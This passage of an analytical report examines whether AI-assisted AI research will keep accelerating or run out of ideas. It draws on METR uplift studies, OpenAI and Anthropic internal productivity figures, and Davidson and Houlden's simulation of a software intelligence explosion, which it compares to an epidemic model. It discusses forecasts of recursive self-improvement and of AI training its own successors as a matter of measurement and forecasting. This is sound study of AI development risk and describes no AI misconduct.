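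From cases like these, Cunningham and Shetty judged that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before stalling. They called this a very loose reading of the evidence. METR's later figures are lower, with a gain of 1.5 per cent corresponding to about three days of human work.

### From fixed problems to open-ended research

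The speedrun is useful for measuring hardening because a faster way to train a tiny model does not, by itself, make anyone a better researcher. This mostly removes the feedback that would otherwise mask the hardening. Measuring the gain from that feedback requires a different experiment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours each to speed up a program that trains an existing model further, working with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

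In the apple-picking model, Fable 5 may lead because it reaches higher branches, or only because it clears the low ones faster. If it is only faster, its lead would shrink over a longer task, because both groups would run out of the same easy improvements. An eight-hour pilot on a single task can't distinguish these explanations, but letting both groups continue until neither made progress could.

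Checking results is also unusually cheap on small fixed problems. A speedrun attempt took less than two minutes in 2026, but METR notes that confirming a new training method at the scale of the largest models can take millions of dollars' worth of computing. Agents that succeed by trying hundreds of small variations would lose much of their advantage at that scale. Some improvements also don't work on larger models. Muon did, but the speedrun's maintainer thought the agents' adjustments would be less useful for other models.

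Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of this wider range of skills, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

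The choice of problem affects how quickly ideas run out. Laboratories that run short of improvements to one training method can work on another, or on how models use tools, but participants in the speedrun can't change the target. A slowdown in the speedrun would therefore be weak evidence that AI research as a whole was slowing. However, if agents remain poor at choosing new problems, they could use up the improvements to existing methods and still depend on people to decide what to work on next.

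## Laboratory reports, forecasts and estimates of what is left

The NanoGPT speedrun has a public record, but the most capable AI researchers work inside companies that publish little. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to release figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures are mainly evidence of the gain, the rise in research speed that better AI brings. Depletion also depends on the headroom, which nobody can observe, so researchers have estimated it indirectly.

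### Tasks that agents finish alone

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reported the figures for longer tasks in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
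|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of task. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Doubling agents' success rate does not double the speed of research. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and the mix changes as the agents improve. Developing a model also takes many steps, and the steps that agents do badly slow the rest. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI warned that its overall pace of progress probably would not rise as fast as its agent metrics. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired many more chips.

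Some of the figures measure effort rather than progress. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the figure in the November report was $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Dividing progress by this spending would make ideas look much harder to find than they are.

### Code, speed and judgement at Anthropic

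Favaro and Clark (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that faster coding alone could raise the output of code only so far if each piece of code still needed as much other work as before. For example, if coding had taken half of engineers' time, output could at most double. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or much of the extra code is worth less.

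Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that its results provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The models can be compared fairly because they all start from the same code, but the size of the speedup depends on how slow that code was. Agents gained far less on the heavily tuned speedrun, which is consistent with agents gaining most where people have already found the fewest improvements.

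Favaro and Clark also tested judgement, which matters more for finding new kinds of ideas. They chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the AI or the human had suggested the better next step. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the human's move was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

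They reported a surplus of ideas at Anthropic, "far more than we have the capacity to pursue", and said that human code review had become a bottleneck. One would expect the opposite from a laboratory that had run out of things to try, though a long list of ideas may contain few good ones.

Favaro and Clark thought it unlikely that the trend would flatten, because no capability they could measure had yet departed from its trend. This is only weak evidence, because a finite frontier would barely affect the first few doublings.

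### How much faster progress has become

Measuring the pace of progress directly is better than counting tasks or code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

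The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 might be the same effect arriving later.

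A new training method would open a fresh stock of improvements, like Burtsev's frontier moving outwards, and raise the pace once, whereas feedback from AI into research would keep raising it if the feedback were strong enough. nostalgebraist described Anthropic's progress as roughly linear since the jump, which favours a new training method as the explanation, but a year of noisy data can't settle the matter. METR thought that AI assistance played a part in late 2025 but that other factors probably played a larger one.

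*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is useful evidence that AI research is not about to run out of ideas, but it covers only what METR could observe over a few months.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said better training methods let models reach higher capability with the same computing power or less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,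 2026) notes that the 10^26 figure includes training after pretraining.

Researchers have recently found many improvements, so the easy ones did not run out years ago. We cannot infer from this how many remain.

The improvements also came from more than one stock of ideas. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. A laboratory could run short of ways to improve its data while many better designs remained to be found, or the reverse.

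### Estimating the headroom

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much improvement is left. They imagined a company whose AI can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and asked how much further the company's software could improve on a fixed stock of chips.

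They started from an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If the company needed 10^28 operations to train an AI system that matches a human expert, its training would be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, they allowed for a range of 100 to a million times.

Human learning is not the best possible either. Davidson and Houlden listed ways to improve on it and guessed how much each might help.

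| Possible improvement on human learning | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
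| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the widest range. It is based on a rule of thumb that language models do best with about 20 words or word fragments of training text per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. By that rule, it would need about two million times as much data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledged that the rule may not apply to brains.

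Multiplying the rows together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the estimate uses 4 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders for catching up with human learning leaves room for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement, with a midpoint of 11. Software and chips together have recently improved AI by about one order of magnitude a year, so this is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

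Davidson and Houlden described the remaining headroom as their most uncertain input. The largest gain in training efficiency they found on record was 100-fold over three years. Even the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues reported for 2019 to 2026 is less than three orders of magnitude, which is half the lowest estimate of what remains, so past experience can't confirm a headroom that large.

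Going by Kaplan's figure, some of it may already be gone. If a company could automate its research with a model trained on 10^26 operations rather than 10^28, the gap to human learning would be a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, and the midpoint would fall from 11 to 9 orders of magnitude. But current models can't replace every researcher, and the strongest may have been trained on more than 10^26 operations.

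### How the simulation runs down

Davidson and Houlden drew each of the simulation's four inputs at random from a range, because thousands of simulated futures are easier to interpret than one.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r, at that point | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Headroom, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
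| p, how many times the pace doubles when research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each doubling of software takes 2^(p·(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter while r is above one and longer once it is below. After every doubling, r falls by the same amount, which Davidson and Houlden chose so that r reaches zero at the limit. If x is the share of the distance to the limit that research has covered, counted in doublings, and r0 is the starting value of r, then

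r = r0·(1 − x)

This is the epidemic formula Re = R0·s, with the remaining distance in place of the susceptible people. The match extends to the speed of research. Adding up the small changes in the pace, and treating the doublings as continuous, gives

ln(v/v0) = p·H·[x + ln(1 − x)/r0]

where v/v0 is the speed relative to the start and H is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the number of software doublings left before the limit. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had recently doubled every three months and supplied half of AI progress. The median headroom of 11 years of AI progress is therefore 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings, which makes H about 61. This is more than the 37 doublings in 11 orders of magnitude because they count software by how much it helps research, which has doubled about twice as fast as training efficiency. The part in square brackets is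 the infected share in an epidemic whose R0 equals r0. Davidson and Houlden did not mention epidemics, but their simulation has the same form as the finite-frontier model.

With the median r0 of 1.2, the epidemic formulas imply that r drops to one a sixth of the way to the limit, after a 70-fold gain in training efficiency. Research is fastest at that point, at about 1.3 times its starting speed. It slows to its starting speed 31 per cent of the way to the limit, after a gain of nearly 3,000-fold. If r0 is 2.4, research speed peaks 58 per cent of the way to the limit, at dozens of times its starting level.

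Across all the simulations, Davidson and Houlden found about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, from software and chips together. Software accounted for about half of that progress, so three years of progress from software alone would require about six years' worth of software improvement.

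To see how much of the result comes from feedback, suppose research jumped to its new speed when AI took over and stayed at that speed until it hit the limit. Fitting three years of progress into one would then require an initial speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60 per cent chance under their range of 2 to 32.

| Progress | Simulated chance | Chance with no change in speed after the jump |
|---|---|---|
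| 3 years or more within one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within one year | 18% | 10% |
| 3 years or more within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within four months | 12% | 0% |

The headline 60 per cent therefore depends almost entirely on the initial jump and hardly at all on whether ideas run out. Feedback and headroom matter for the more extreme outcomes. A reader could accept the first row while doubting that research would accelerate at all, and without taking a view on depletion.

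The estimate of the initial jump rests on small surveys and rough calculations. Five researchers estimated how much such AI would speed up progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, averaging about 5. That implies a tenfold speed-up for software alone. Other methods gave 15 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

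### Objections to the simulation

The assumption that r falls steadily bears most directly on depletion, and Davidson and Houlden said it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply while the limit is still far away, if most of the remaining improvements need enormous experiments. Or r might hold steady until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. With the median r0 of 1.2, research would then accelerate for ten orders of magnitude instead of fewer than two.

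Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in the median case of the simulation the acceleration ends after 1.8 orders of magnitude. Progress continues for several more because research is still very fast when it starts to slow, as in the overshoot of an epidemic.

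Another objection is that past estimates of r come from years when the stock of chips grew fast, which makes methods suited to large training runs look better than they would with a fixed stock. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepted this but argued that the correction is probably small.

He illustrated it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the extra chips, the company should train a model with the new methods using only 10^25 operations, then estimate how many operations the old methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25, the new methods are really 2.5 times as efficient.

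In that example r falls by about 17 per cent. In 2025 Davidson and Houlden had cut their estimate of r by 44 per cent for the same reason, from 3 to 1.7, and then to 1.2 to account for the headroom that research would use up before full automation. If the smaller cut is right, the same steps give a starting r of about 1.75, and research would accelerate over 43 per cent of the distance to the limit instead of 17 per cent. The reply relies on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and Davidson asked the companies to publish the data that would test it.

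In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic suggested that laboratories report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Those figures would help to estimate the gain and the research effort, but not how fast the remaining ideas are getting harder.

The simulation also assumes that AI takes over all research at once. In a variant, AI adds 10 per cent to the pace of software progress at first, and the boost grows steadily to its full size over five years. The chance of ten years' progress within one year is 32 per cent in the variant, compared with 18 per cent in the original, because the variant starts with more headroom and a higher r.

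If this variant starts in August 2025, when the paper came out, and the full boost is the median value of 8, it predicts that by October 2026 software progress would be about 2.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2. But the full range of boosts allows anything from 1.2 to 4.7 times, so the variant would have been hard to refute.

### Forecasts and interviews

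In 2025 METR ran a pilot survey that asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

Both forecasts are now partly out of date. By October 2026, with about three years left, Anthropic's rate of progress had already roughly doubled, and the top of METR's range was close to threefold. A threefold acceleration has not clearly happened, so the forecasts may still come true as stated, but 8 per cent now looks too low. The doubling applies to one company and to tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't settle the question for the whole field.

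Other forecasts have moved in the same direction. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" on time, and it aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Mowshowitz, progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

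The boldest forecast is in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", at which capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

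Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds. Extrapolating a growth rate assumes that the reproduction number stays constant, and early epidemic forecasts that ignored depletion were wrong because they made the same assumption. But a forecaster who expects depletion to slow progress within a year needs evidence that so little room for progress remains, and neither METR nor the laboratories have reported any.

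Interviews and development costs give conflicting impressions of how much chips limit research. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If chips mattered as much as their two-thirds share of development costs suggests, the same cut would slow progress by nearly 80 per cent. The researchers may know how to work around a shortage, or they may underestimate how much they depend on large experiments.

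Researchers also disagree about whether the ideas are becoming scarcer. The two speedrun contributors METR interviewed thought they were, while Favaro and Clark described more ideas than Anthropic could pursue. Anthropic's staff can switch to another problem when one stops producing results, but the speedrunners could not. The experience of Anthropic's staff is therefore weaker evidence about how quickly any single stock of ideas runs out.
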